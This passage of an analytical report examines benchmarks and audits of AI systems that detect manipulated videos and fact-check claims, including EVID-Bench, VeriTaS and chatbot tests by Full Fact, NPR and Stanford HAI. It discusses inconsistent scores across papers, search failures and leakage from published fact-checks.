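Neither figure seems to come from a new test. Zhao and colleagues took theirs from *FakeSV-VLM*, and Li and colleagues' figures are identical to those Zhang and colleagues published with Fact-R1. The original paper, *FakingRecipe* (2024), reports 85.35%, so 69.5% is the outlier. Other models show a similar pattern.

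| Accuracy (%) | FakeSV, in *FakeSV-VLM* | FakeSV, in Zhang and colleagues | FakeTT, in *FakeSV-VLM* | FakeTT, in Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FakingRecipe | 84.69 | 69.5 | 79.26 | 71.0 |
| SV-FEND | 80.81 | 67.1 | 77.26 | 67.6 |
| BERT (text only) | 78.41 | 65.4 | 70.90 | 68.7 |
| InternVL2.5-8B, not trained for the task | 64.39 | 49.8 | 46.82 | 43.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, not trained for the task | 64.21 | 55.6 | 45.82 | 54.9 |

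The data split doesn't seem to be the cause, because all of these papers test on the most recent 15% of the videos. SIEVE's FakeSV test set has 542 videos, and the percentages in *FakingRecipe* and *FakeSV-VLM* are consistent with a test set of that size. Zhang and colleagues round their figures too much to check them the same way.

The inputs differ. Zhang and colleagues translated FakeSV's Chinese titles into English, which could remove clues in the wording. *FakeSV-VLM* gives its own model, BERT and the untrained models an extra field that names the news event. That field can't explain FakingRecipe's high score, because *FakingRecipe* reached 85.35% with only the video, its sound and its title.

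The training may differ too, but Zhang and colleagues describe it inconsistently. They write in one sentence that the older detectors were trained on FakeSV, FakeTT and FakeVV together, and in another that these detectors were trained only on FakeVV. A detector trained only on FakeVV's altered titles would have had no training on the deceptions that people post on TikTok or Douyin.

The score differences in the table seem to have more than one cause. InternVL2.5-8B had no training on any of these datasets, yet its two FakeSV scores differ by 14.6 points, so training data can't be the whole explanation. Its scores on FakeTT, which needed no translation, differ by only 2.9 points, and Qwen2.5-VL's differ in the opposite direction. Translation may therefore have hurt performance on FakeSV, though the prompts and the event field could also matter. But FakingRecipe and SV-FEND also lost 8 to 10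 points on FakeTT, which may reflect a difference in training. The published results don't establish the causes, and doing so would require rerunning the same detector while changing one of these conditions at a time.

Until then, comparisons across the papers give absurd results. FactGuard's 79.3% on FakeSV would put it behind the original FakingRecipe, which it beats by 9.8 points in its own table. Measuring each system's gain over FakingRecipe doesn't solve the problem:

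| On FakeSV | FakingRecipe in the same table | New system | Gain | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactGuard | 69.5% | 79.3% | 9.8 points | 32% |
| SIEVE | 84.69% | 92.62% | 7.9 points | 52% |

FactGuard gains more points, but SIEVE removes a larger share of the errors. Even the comparisons within SIEVE's table aren't entirely like for like, because SIEVE doesn't use the event field. This makes its 2.4-point lead over FakeSV-VLM more impressive than it looks.

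### What a trustworthy evaluation would report

- The exact test videos, inputs and training data for every system, and which baseline scores the researchers copied from other papers.
- Accuracy on each kind of deception and on genuine videos, with the number of videos in each group.
- Grades for the reasoning behind right and wrong verdicts separately.
- The judge's full prompt and everything it saw, which should include the frames and pages that the system relied on.
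- How often the judge passes bad reasoning and rejects good reasoning, measured against at least two people for each system.
- How often the verdict changes when someone removes or alters the evidence that the system cites.

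## Can models find and compare other footage on the open web?

Models can often find other footage and use it to expose a video spliced from several real recordings, but they can rarely explain what is false when AI has changed part of a real recording. The main evidence comes from EVID-Bench, the benchmark in *When Seeing Is Not Believing*. The best of nine models, GPT-5.5, found 61.43% of the false points in the videos but fully explained only 43.24% of the videos.

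### 222 videos that look genuine

The system receives a video with no caption or claim. It has to find the original recording, or other footage of the same event, and then state what someone changed. Answering only "fake" earns no credit, so the task is harder than SIEVE's, where a few clues were usually enough to choose the right label.

All 222 videos start from genuine YouTube footage. In 72 of them, the researchers used AI tools to swap faces, alter objects or insert new shots. Nine professional editors made the other 150 by cutting, reordering or combining real footage. Each video's maker listed three to five things that are false in it, and the whole team reviewed the list. For a cycling video, for example, one item is that the editor joined footage from the Tokyo and Paris Olympics into a single race. These lists are more dependable than most labels because the people who wrote them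 knew what they had changed.

The researchers kept only videos that fooled GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro when the models couldn't search. The test was stricter for AI-altered videos, which qualified only if both models looked for visible flaws and missed the change. For edited videos, Gemini described the video and GPT-5.5 checked whether the description matched the false story the editor intended. Gemini's prompt didn't mention manipulation, so the test shows that the false story convinces a model that hasn't been asked to check for manipulation. A model that had been asked might have noticed some of the edits.

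### How the search works

Every model runs in the same pipeline:

1. Plan. The model receives 64 evenly spaced frames, without sound. It lists the people, places, events and on-screen text, looks for signs of manipulation, and guesses which parts are genuine. It then writes one search query of 5 to 12 words. It leaves out anything that looks synthetic, because searching for an invented object would lead away from the source.
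2. Search. A search service returns one YouTube video.
3. Filter. The model compares 16 frames from each video and decides whether the new one is relevant. Its instructions are to keep doubtful candidates.
4. Compare. The model looks at 64 frames from each video and writes a list of false points, treating the video it found as the truth.
5. Judge. Working only from its written notes, the model decides whether they explain the manipulation. If they don't, it writes a query for the missing evidence and searches again.

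If a search fails or the filter rejects the result, the model reviews the original frames and the titles of the wrong results, then writes a new query. The process stops after at most six rounds. All the searches are for YouTube videos, so EVID-Bench tests how well models search one very large site, not the whole web.

### Spliced recordings are much easier than AI changes

The counts below follow from GPT-5.5's published percentages, which are averages over three runs.

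| Manipulation | What is false | False points found | Videos fully explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity swap | AI replaces a person's face | 8 of 72 (11%) | 1 of 24 |
| Object manipulation | AI adds, removes or replaces an object | 10 of 72 (14%) | 1 of 24 |
| Synthetic insertion | An AI-generated shot interrupts real footage | 12 of 72 (17%) | 2 of 24 |
| Selective omission | Important parts are missing | 70 of 96 (73%) | 15 of 25 |
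| Causal inversion | A new order reverses cause and effect | 52 of 94 (55%) | 9 of 25 |
| Manipulative montage | Rearranged shots create a false impression | 74 of 100 (74%) | 13 of 25 |
| Narrative fabrication | Unrelated clips tell an invented story | 88 of 107 (82%) | 14 of 27 |
| Magnitude manipulation | Other footage makes an event look more or less serious | 91 of 92 (99%) | 20 of 23 |
| Contextual fabrication | Splicing puts real footage in the wrong time, place or context | 92 of 104 (88%) | 21 of 25 |
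| All | | 497 of 809 (61%) | 96 of 222 (43%) |

The figures for magnitude manipulation can't both be right, because one missed point can leave only one video incomplete, not three. The mistake is too small to affect the overall result.

A video spliced from several recordings gives the model more to search for and usually differs a lot from each source, whereas an AI edit can be confined to one object. In a home-repair tutorial, AI had replaced a broom on the wall with a large hammer, and the tools in the presenter's hands with a wrench and a wooden stick. The model under test had the original for comparison but reported "No object manipulation detected" and called the altered version a faithful copy. It missed the changes even though the comparison prompt lists face swaps and replaced objects as things to look for and explains how to describe them.

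Ordinary AI-image detectors didn't solve the problem either. The researchers ran two of them, AIDE and UnivFD, on 64 frames per video. When they averaged the scores across frames, AIDE flagged 4.2% of the AI-altered videos and UnivFD flagged none. When one suspicious frame was enough to flag a video, each detector flagged about 70% of the altered videos, but AIDE also flagged 55% of genuine videos and UnivFD flagged 78%. A watermark check can settle some cases, as in Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Officer Helping Mother Bear Free Her Stuck Cub* (2026), but the pipeline doesn't include one.

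The subject of a video also matters. GPT-5.5 fully explained 22 of the 37 videos about education and skills but only 3 of the 36 product and restaurant reviews. Reviews often show generic scenes, with no named person or event to search for.

According to *When Seeing Is Not Believing*, the gap between points found and videos fully explained shows that models struggle to combine several pieces of evidence. Some gap is inevitable, though, because a single missed point fails a video. GPT-5.5 fully explained 96 videos, but would have fully explained only about 70 if its misses had been spread at random among the videos of each type. Its successes were therefore concentrated in certain videos, perhaps the ones for which it found the right footage.

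### People are better at spotting AI changes

Three computer science researchers with video-editing experience tried 54 of the videos, six of each type, and could search the web. They found 57.50% of the false points and fully explained 37.04% of the videos. These results are close to GPT-5.5's, but the researchers and the model did well on different videos.

| False points found / videos fully explained (%) | People, 54 videos | GPT-5.5, 222 videos |
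|---|---|---|
| AI changes | 64.8 / 44.4 | 13.9 / 5.6 |
| Edits within one recording | 62.0 / 38.9 | 67.6 / 49.3 |
| Edits across several recordings | 48.0 / 27.8 | 89.4 / 73.3 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-5.5 on AI-altered videos, because the researchers had discarded any that it could recognize by eye. Even so, people fully explained 8 of 18 such videos, which shows that many of the changes can be found.

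People may have done worse on videos spliced from several recordings because they had more sources to track down. A model can also recognize far more athletes, programs and places than most people. The participants weren't professional fact-checkers, so these results don't show that GPT-5.5 is as good as one.

The researchers also tested three models on 60 genuine videos, where the correct answer was that nothing was false. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each raised a false alarm on three videos (5.0%), and Gemini 3.1 Pro on ten (16.7%). Gemini did worst on reviews, where the researchers think it mistook ordinary cuts for manipulation. They didn't test GPT-5.5 this way, so its higher score on manipulated videos could come with more false alarms.

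Even a 5% false-positive rate matters when most videos are genuine. If a platform checks 1,000 videos and 50 are manipulated, a system with that rate would wrongly flag about 48 of the 950 genuine ones. If it also caught all 50 fakes, about half of its flags would be wrong. At Gemini's rate, about three quarters would be wrong.

These results may overstate how well the pipeline recognizes genuine videos. It writes false points only after finding a relevant video to compare, so a genuine video also passes if the search finds nothing useful.

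### How often does the search find the original?

Reverse image search worked poorly for these videos. The researchers submitted 16 frames from each video to Google Lens and kept the top ten results for each frame. These results, up to 160 pages per video, included the original for only 26% of the videos. GPT-5.5's text searches found the original for 60%, with at most six results.

Google Lens can match a frame that someone used as a thumbnail or cover image, but it doesn't reliably index the frames inside a video. A text search can find the same video through names and events in its title or description.

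| | Original source found (%) | False points found (%) | Videos fully explained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60 | 61.4 | 43.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54 | 58.3 | 38.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52 | 55.1 | 34.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 52 | 53.8 | 35.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32 | 55.9 | 36.9 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 31 | 53.4 | 34.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30 | 53.6 | 34.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 23 | 48.8 | 33.3 |

The lower half of the table shows, surprisingly, that Qwen3-VL fully explained a third of the videos but found the original for less than a quarter. It must therefore have explained at least one video in ten without finding the original. In some of these cases, it may have found other footage of the same event, which can also expose an edit. It might also have noticed clues in the video itself, then picked a likely explanation from the kinds of manipulation listed in the prompt. The researchers didn't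 score a version without search, so we can't tell how much of any model's success came from the footage it found.

In *Video-Browser*, Liang, Shu and colleagues (2025) separate finding a video from understanding it. They wrote questions that can only be answered by watching particular videos, and used 450 of them in a test with a fixed collection of about 12,000 videos. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 82.7% correctly when given the right video, but only 39.8% when it had to find the video itself. The questions were about music, sports, films and other subjects, not fact-checks, but the results show how much accuracy a model can lose when it has to search.

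Finding the right video is hard mainly because video search engines match words in titles, descriptions and tags, while the question is often about something on screen. When Gemini wrote the queries, a basic keyword search ranked the right video first for 15.0% of the questions and in the top ten for 29.9%. EVID-Bench's pipeline takes only one result per search, so it would probably find more sources if it looked through several.

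A system that looks through more results needs a way to choose among them without much computation. Liang and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-8B small grids with 18 frames from each candidate video. When the right video was among the ten results, the model chose it 75.3% of the time, compared with 57.4% when it had only the titles and other text. This suggests that a brief look at each result could help a fact-checking system too.

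### Why more searching and more frames can hurt

GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-Plus both did best on EVID-Bench with six search rounds, 64 frames and a resolution of 480p. The models missed evidence at lower settings and had more chances to make mistakes at higher ones. *When Seeing Is Not Believing* includes an example for each setting, with the other two held constant.

| Setting raised | What is false in the video | False points found | Explanation at the higher setting |
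|---|---|---|---|
| Search rounds, 6 to 8 | AI has replaced three faces in a CPR lesson | 3 of 3 → 1 of 3 | Mostly AI-generated teaching material and false branding |
| Resolution, 480p to 720p | A successful sofa repair looks like damage from a cleaner | 4 of 4 → 1 of 4 | Added subtitles and reordered shots |
| Frames, 64 to 128 | Two Olympic cycling races look like one | 3 of 3 → 1 of 3 | Digitally altered jerseys |

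In the CPR case, six rounds were enough to find the original lesson and identify the three swapped faces. The extra rounds added a Canadian Red Cross tutorial on the same subject, which the filter kept because it is instructed to favor keeping doubtful candidates. The model then compared the input with the tutorial as if the tutorial were the source, and treated normal differences between two courses, such as the logo and the order of the steps, as evidence of forgery.

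The extra points may also have displaced the right ones. The final answer contains three to five points, and four of the first five the system collected came from the Red Cross comparison. Filtering the points more strictly, or ranking them before answering, might therefore prevent much of the harm from additional searches.

The editor of the sofa video put the repaired sofa first, then the removal of its old paint, then its original damaged state, so that the cleaner seems to have ruined it. The model found the same source at 480p and 720p, but it explained this false story only at 480p. At 720p, it mostly listed the subtitles and moved shots, without saying what they would lead a viewer to believe.

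In the cycling case too, the model found the same source videos at both settings, so the extra frames changed only its interpretation. With 64 frames, it identified footage of the Tokyo course in the middle of the Paris race. With 128, it detected that the leader's jersey didn't match the winner's and concluded that someone had recolored it, when the simpler explanation was that they were different riders in different races.

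The best settings probably depend on the model and the rest of the pipeline. They also came from the same 222 videos as the main results, so those scores may be slightly higher than they would be on new videos.

### Where the investigations go wrong

Models often build an explanation around a prominent detail that has nothing to do with the manipulation. One editor rearranged a balanced video comparison of the DJI Pocket 4 and the iPhone 17 Pro Max cameras so that it favored the DJI. Qwen3-VL-235B instead described the video as comparing a real product with a fictional one, the iPhone 17 Pro Max. The phone is real, but it may have been too new to appear in the model's training data. A search for the name could have corrected the mistake, but the pipeline searches only for videos to compare.

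Another common error is mistaking synthetic footage for real footage from another source. One altered laptop review included AI-generated shots of two MacBooks on a white desk, a student in a library and a video editor at work. Gemini 3 Flash found the original review and detected that the altered version contained extra material. But it attributed that material to two real YouTube channels, Max Tech and Linus Tech Tips, and kept searching for a Max Tech video to confirm this. No search could have found an earlier video containing the shots, because none existed. A failed search alone can't prove that footage has no source, so a system needs some other way to reach that conclusion.

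Models can also keep varying a search that isn't working. One video combined campus vlogs, a family camping trip and storm footage to make it look as if one person had lived through a disaster. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly estimated that there was more than one source, but it searched only for the title of a vlog, "Cleo takes final year". Its later queries added words such as "morning routine" and "South Africa" but never covered the camping trip or the storm. It found no source and identified no valid false points.

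After a failed search, the model is already prompted to choose the angle most different from its earlier queries, but that wasn't enough. A program could instead require at least one search for each suspected source. Searches can also stray too far. Qwen3.5-Plus searched for incidental details in the same video, including a coffee brand and the pattern on some bedding. In *Watching, Reasoning and Searching*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) also say that a central weakness of video agents is losing track of a video's original clues during long searches.

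Finally, a model may stop once it finds the source, even if it hasn't identified the manipulation. In a review of power tools, the editor had reordered the tests so that Makita seemed to win and a stronger rival seemed to fail. Qwen3.5-Plus found the original on the official channel, matched the frames and stopped searching. It attributed the deception to misleading on-screen text and missed the false ranking.

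More searching probably wouldn't have helped, because the model already had the right video. It needed to compare the order of the tests more carefully, but after a comparison the pipeline only lets it stop or search for another video. The model also decides whether to stop using only its written notes, so it can't go back and check the frames for details the notes left out. According to *When Seeing Is Not Believing*, the pipeline's most common failure is finding the right source but identifying the wrong manipulation.

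### How reliable are the scores?

The model judges are more trustworthy in this study than in most of the studies so far. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each compare a system's points with the reference points, and the majority decides. On 182 points from 50 videos, they agreed with the majority of three human raters 94.51% of the time for GPT-5.5's answers and 90.66% for Qwen3.5-Plus's. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.886 and 0.811 respectively. The judges were slightly stricter than the raters, rejecting six of GPT-5.5's points that the raters accepted and accepting four that the raters rejected.

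All three judges are among the nine tested models. The researchers checked agreement only for GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-Plus, so they can't rule out that the judges favor their own answers or those of related models.

A larger problem is that the scores don't penalize extra accusations. In the CPR example with six rounds, the system listed five points and got full marks because three matched the reference. A system could therefore "fully explain" a video while making two false claims about it. The judges, like FactGuard's, can't see the footage.

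With only 222 videos, GPT-5.5's score of 43.24% has a margin of error of about 6.5 percentage points. The published error ranges are much narrower because they cover only the variation between repeated runs on the same videos. GPT-5.5 fully explained ten more videos than Claude Opus 4.6, and a different selection of videos could easily change that lead. Within a single type of manipulation, one video changes the score by about four points. Repeating the test later might also give different results because search results change.

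Because the researchers constructed the videos, the scores could underestimate or overestimate performance on real misinformation. Discarding the AI-altered videos that GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro could recognize made the test harder, especially for those two models. Real posts also come with captions, account names and sound, which often help a checker. But the editors picked source videos that were public on YouTube and suitable for finding again, whereas the original of a real misleading clip may be deleted, in a private chat or on another platform.

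OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, but no one seems to have published EVID-Bench results for them. The low scores on changes made with AI therefore reflect what models could do in mid-2026, and the newer models may do much better. They may also recognize some of the changes from the video alone, so a new test would need a version without search to show how much the other footage helps.

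## How well do the tools work on breaking news and a changing web?

Search helps most with new claims, but most models that use it are still less accurate on them than on old ones. The best evidence comes from *VeriTaS*, a benchmark that adds new claims every quarter. For six of the eight models tested, search reduced errors more on claims from early 2026 than on a sample going back to 2020. Even with search, seven of the eight made larger errors on the newer claims.

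Most benchmarks contain a fixed set of claims that someone has already fact-checked, so search-based systems score higher on them than they would on the day a rumor starts.

### One claim in its first hour, after a day and after a month

Suppose someone posts the Harrowford flood photograph with its false caption at 8 a.m. on 14 October 2026. The same claim gets easier to check as time passes.

| Time of the check | What a search can find | How the system may have got the right verdict |
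|---|---|---|
| 9 a.m. that day | Copies of the post, and the newspaper article from March 2019 | By finding the earlier copy and working out what it proves |
| The next day | Also a fact-check and a statement from the council | By copying the fact-check |
| A month later | Also dozens of pages that repeat the fact-check | By copying any of them, or from memory if its training data is recent enough |

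Researchers usually test models months or years after a claim spread, when the answer may be both on the web and in the model's training data. Access to the answer can raise scores substantially. When DeVerna and Yan gave models summaries of PolitiFact's articles, the best macro F1 was 0.90, compared with 0.27 without them, according to Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*.

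Leakage is a problem only for testing, since an assistant that passes on a published fact-check is doing its job.

Claims can also become harder to check over time, because posts disappear. While building *VeriTaS*, the researchers dropped 105,000 fact-checks, more than half of those they had at that stage, because they couldn't get a usable copy of the original post.

### What the usual countermeasures leave open

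One countermeasure is to limit search results by date. In the *VeriTaS* tests, a model can run up to five searches per claim. For each search, a program takes Google's top ten results, keeps only those published before the claim, and tries to open the first three that remain.

A date limit can fail to exclude pages that changed after they first appeared. If the Harrowford newspaper later added a note about the false caption to its 2019 article, the page might still carry its 2019 date. The claim's date may also be wrong. About 1,200 of the fact-checks in the original collection dated the claim later than the fact-check, which is impossible. The researchers removed those, but smaller mistakes are harder to notice.

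The date limit can also be too strict. Someone checking the Harrowford caption at noon could read a statement that the council published at 10 a.m., but the filter would drop it. A test with a date limit therefore most resembles a check made in the first few minutes.

Blocking fact-checking sites, as Wang and colleagues did for EviScene, removes the most direct source of the verdict, but other sites often repeat it. For example, the Northern Times newspaper's website carried *Fact check*, a roundup by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact. A filter that blocks only Full Fact's own site would let that page through.

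Neither method stops a model from remembering the answer. To prevent that, researchers have to keep adding claims that are newer than the model's training data. *VeriTaS* plans to do so every quarter until at least the end of 2028, at a cost of about $660 per quarter plus computing time. It warns that only the latest quarter is generally suitable for reliable testing. A model trained on data from after March 2026 would need newer claims than the ones described below, so its score wouldn't be strictly comparable with scores on those claims.

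New claims still need a date limit on search, because each one enters the benchmark only after a professional has checked it. The supply of new claims depends on fact-checkers continuing to publish, and the number of articles they label for search engines in a format called ClaimReview has fallen since early 2025.

### How the renewed benchmark works

*VeriTaS* has 25,000 claims from 104 fact-checking organizations in 54 languages, with 1,000 for each quarter from the start of 2020 through March 2026. The claims come with 8,692 images and 5,334 videos. Building the dataset is mostly automated. Models find the original post, rewrite the claim so that it makes sense by itself, and turn the fact-checker's verdict into scores.

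The scores run from −1 (clearly negative) to 1 (clearly positive), with 0 for "not enough information". Separate scores cover whether each image or video is authentic, whether the post describes it correctly, whether the claim is true, and whether it leaves out important context. The overall score is the lowest of the last three, so a true claim with an AI-generated illustration can still score well overall, as long as the post doesn't misrepresent the picture.

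The main measure is the mean squared error,

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat{s}_i - s_i)^2,$$

where $\hat{s}_i$ is the system's score for claim $i$ and $s_i$ is the correct one. Calling a clearly false claim clearly true adds $(1-(-1))^2 = 4$ to the sum, while answering "not enough information" adds only 1. A system that always gave that answer would have an error of about 1.

Half of the claims in each quarter are acceptable and half are false or misleading. Fact-checkers rarely publish on acceptable claims (about 0.3% of the collection), so models wrote most of the acceptable claims by correcting false ones. The Harrowford caption, for example, might become "Harrowford in March 2019". If the corrected claims have a recognizable style, a model could use it to identify them as acceptable. The researchers found little sign of this. GPT-5.2 had a somewhat smaller error on corrected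 claims than on original true ones, and Gemini 3 Pro did about equally well on both.

The automatic scores seem dependable. People independently scored 204 of the claims, and 97.5% of their scores matched the automatic ones when the researchers grouped both into negative, uncertain and positive.

### How much harder are new claims?

The older sample in this table has 100 claims from each quarter, including the latest. Lower is better.

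| Mean squared error, without → with search | Sample from 2020 to March 2026 | January to March 2026 only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.363 → 0.305 | 0.453 → 0.183 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.334 → 0.158 | 0.632 → 0.275 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.309 → 0.234 | 0.636 → 0.388 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.520 → 0.325 | 0.701 → 0.353 |
| GPT-4o | 0.565 → 0.609 | 0.826 → 0.841 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.735 → 0.641 | 0.943 → 0.863 |
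| Gemma 4 31B | 0.525 → 0.265 | 0.675 → 0.360 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.600 → 0.267 | 0.887 → 0.318 |

Without search, every model did worse on the newest claims. An old benchmark therefore overstates how accurate a model will be on today's news. It can also understate how much search will help, because the model learned some of the answers in training.

Claude Opus 4.6 was the only model that did better on the newest claims when it could search. It's unclear why, and each figure comes from a single run.

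The researchers also plotted each model's error without search against the date of the claim. On average, the error rose from about 0.6 for claims dated before the model's training data ended to more than 0.8 for later claims. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it rose from about 0.3 to more than 0.7. The same pattern appeared in claims with no image or video, so the growing share of video doesn't explain the rise.

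The lowest error on the newest claims was 0.183, equivalent to getting one claim in 22 completely backwards and the rest exactly right. The researchers consider 0.1 a reasonable standard for acceptable fact-checking. Newer models may well have reached it.

Without search, several models tended to call everything false. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, had an error of 0.049 on false or misleading claims but 1.210 on acceptable ones, which is higher than the error from never giving a verdict. With search, its error on acceptable claims fell to 0.643, while its error on false or misleading claims rose to 0.132. A benchmark made up mostly of false claims would hide this problem and could make search look harmful.

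DEFAME, a specialized agent with four search tools, did worse than the same model with ordinary web search in all three comparisons (0.282 against 0.183 with Claude Opus 4.6). The gap was largest on videos.

Fixed benchmarks also become outdated as the kinds of fakes people post change. By the end of 2025, AI-generated media appeared in more than 25% of the claims. Full Fact, a large fact-checking charity, reports in *What's the harm?* (2026) that false AI-generated content makes up nearly a quarter of everything it checks.

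### Chatbots before and after the fact-check appears

During the four-day conflict between India and Pakistan in 2025, social media users asked chatbots to verify breaking news claims and got more falsehoods, according to The Star's *Hey chatbot, is this true?* (2025).

Full Fact published an analysis in August 2026 that comes close to testing how chatbots handle a claim in its first hours. Starting in February, its reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim they were checking. They put the question to ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models just before publishing their article on the claim, and again afterwards.

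In five months they recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after. A single error can involve several models. The table sorts the 33 pre-publication errors by the main mistake.

| Mistake before the fact-check appeared | Errors |
|---|---|
| Accepted an AI-generated, edited or otherwise fake picture or video as genuine | 14 |
| Gave genuine footage or a genuine picture the wrong event, place or date | 10 |
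| Took a video game or television drama for real footage | 2 |
| Called genuine footage AI-generated | 1 |
| Made a false statement about something other than a picture or video | 6 |

In one of the ten examples, which concerns the false rumor about protests in Albania, Grok and Gemini 2.5 Flash misidentified a video of Spanish football fans as a protest. Full Fact doesn't report how many questions it asked, so the list shows the kinds of mistakes chatbots make but not how often they make them.

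Some errors disappeared as soon as a fact-check was online. ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini 2.5 Pro all classified an AI-generated picture of a damaged Ryanair plane window as real, then gave the right verdict after the fact-check was published. If researchers used this claim in a benchmark today without a date limit on search results, they would probably score all three models as correct, even though all three were wrong before publication.

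Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro still said that a fake picture of Earth, supposedly taken on the Artemis II mission, was genuine. Gemini 3.1 Pro still mistook real footage of a 2020 market fire for AI-generated video. Grok corrected its mistake about a quotation from New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but then wrongly said that he wasn't the mayor.

OpenAI and Google objected to the method. The charity reached the models through a developer service, not the apps most people use, and two of its three Gemini models were from an older generation. OpenAI also pointed out that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the image or video files. This is a serious limitation, because a model that can't open the post has to guess what it shows. That might explain why ChatGPT identified a picture of a supposed political rally in Wigan as a car boot sale.

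Google said that when it tried the same claims on the Gemini website, the chatbot "consistently debunked" them. But Google ran that test after the charity had contacted it, when the fact-checks were already online. The result is encouraging for people who ask after fact-checks are published, but it doesn't show what Gemini would have answered in the first few hours.

### Answers that change from day to day

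A chatbot can change from a wrong answer to a right one without finding new evidence. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from its AI benchmark, the charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 text questions every day for ten weeks, on subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff scored the answers on whether they were accurate, up to date, consistent, open about sources and uncertainty, and balanced on civic questions.

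The chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the main falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions. But they sometimes presented old figures or policies as current, or applied the rules of one part of the UK to all of it. They were also clearly inconsistent in a handful of cases, including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

Random variation in a chatbot's answers can affect any test that asks a question once before an event and once after it. Suppose a chatbot gives the right answer on 80% of days, at random. It will be wrong before the event and right after it $0.2 \times 0.8 = 16\%$ of the time, even if nothing on the web has changed. Corrections that cite a new fact-check, such as Grok's about a fake image of burning ambulances, are therefore much better evidence that the chatbot used new information than a changed answer alone.

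Asking the same question every day shows that an answer is unstable, but not why. The company might have updated the model, the search results might have changed, or the model might give different answers to identical requests. Asking several times on the same day would help isolate the last cause.

### Chatbots against search engines

Chatbots did better in a test that NPR, the American public broadcaster, ran with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), six chatbots with web access correctly rejected false stories about three-quarters of the time. The researchers chose 15 stories spread by Russia, China, Iran or groups aligned with them. For each story, they wrote a neutral question and a question that assumed the story was true, such as one asking why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact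 shelled.

An answer counted as a success only if it began correctly, accurately analyzed the claim or its source at some point, and reached the right conclusion. Meta AI failed on a false story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France. It attributed the story to a magazine that had never published it, and did not mention the lack of official confirmation until the sixth paragraph.

To compare chatbots with four search engines, NPR used a looser standard. A chatbot failed if it didn't challenge the falsehood at all, and a search engine failed if the only relevant links on its first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. By this measure, the chatbots failed less often than the search engines. The AI summaries above ordinary search results failed more often than the links did, although Google's summaries rejected most of the falsehoods while Bing's missed most of them.

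The comparison is lenient to both sides, because a chatbot's answer can pass with a vague caveat and a page of bad links can pass if it includes one good one. The test is also small, with 180 chatbot answers about 15 stories. Its questions are now less useful for another test, because Microsoft's search engine no longer writes summaries for the failed queries that NPR sent to the company, and Google has updated some of its responses.

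Earlier NewsGuard audits show why web access has mixed effects. Between August 2024 and August 2025, as chatbots gained live search, the share of false answers rose from 18% to 35%, The Decoder reports, while refusals fell from 31% to zero. If all the other answers correctly rejected the false claims, the share of correct rejections rose from 51% to 65%. Among questions the chatbots answered, the false share rose from 26% to 35%, so nearly half of the apparent increase came from the drop in refusals.

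### Why the tests disagree

The charity's list of errors and the 75% success rate seem to conflict because the tests measure different things. A fourth test helps explain the differences. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) tested six chatbots in February 2026 on 2,100 multiple-choice questions, which researchers wrote from BBC stories published the same day.

| Test | Material | Wording | Age of the claim or news | Result |
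|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Fact, before and after | Posts with images or video, and other claims | Neutral | Just before the fact-check, then after it | 39 major errors, no rate |
| Full Fact, daily benchmark | Text | Same questions every day | Mostly long-running subjects | Often reliable, sometimes outdated or inconsistent |
| NPR | Text | Half neutral, half leading | Up to about seven months | About 75% of falsehoods rejected |
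| Stanford HAI | Text, multiple choice | Neutral, plus a set with false details | Same day | 88% correct on the neutral questions |

The age of the claim probably explains part of the difference. Many of the propaganda stories were months old, so journalists and fact-checkers had had time to publish corrections. Morgan Wack, a researcher whom NPR interviewed, has found that AI tools make more mistakes when reliable sources are scarce and questionable ones are common. This is often the case in the first hours of a rumor.

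The wording of a question also has a large effect on accuracy. Stanford HAI describes a test in which four models answered 88% to 96% of ordinary questions correctly. On a second set of questions, each with one false detail, their accuracy fell to between 19% (GPT-5) and 70% (Grok 4). Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false details but still answered only 55% of the questions correctly.

Language also affects which pages a chatbot finds. Average accuracy was 79.3% in Hindi and between 88.9% and 91.3% in the other five regional services. In a separate test, NewsGuard asked DeepSeek in Mandarin about a petition against Taiwan's president, and DeepSeek cited Russian state media for a false figure in response. The test with NPR used only English.

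### Missing evidence or misread evidence?

In the same-day news test, most mistakes began with the search. Stanford HAI classified all 1,497 wrong answers with the help of three models. In 38.8%, the chatbot found no relevant material. In another 32.7%, it answered from a page on the same subject that gave different facts. For example, a BBC Hindi article put India's share of the world's merchant sailors at 7%, but a chatbot found an English page that gave 10–12% and answered 10%.

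When the chatbots found the right article, they almost always answered correctly. That result may not carry over to images, because the test used multiple-choice questions about facts stated in an article. Accuracy fell by 16–17% when the researchers removed the options. To check a photograph, a model also has to recognize whether two pictures show the same scene and work out what an earlier date proves. Chen and colleagues' image-checking agent misjudged about a quarter of its image pairs even when it had all the evidence it needed.

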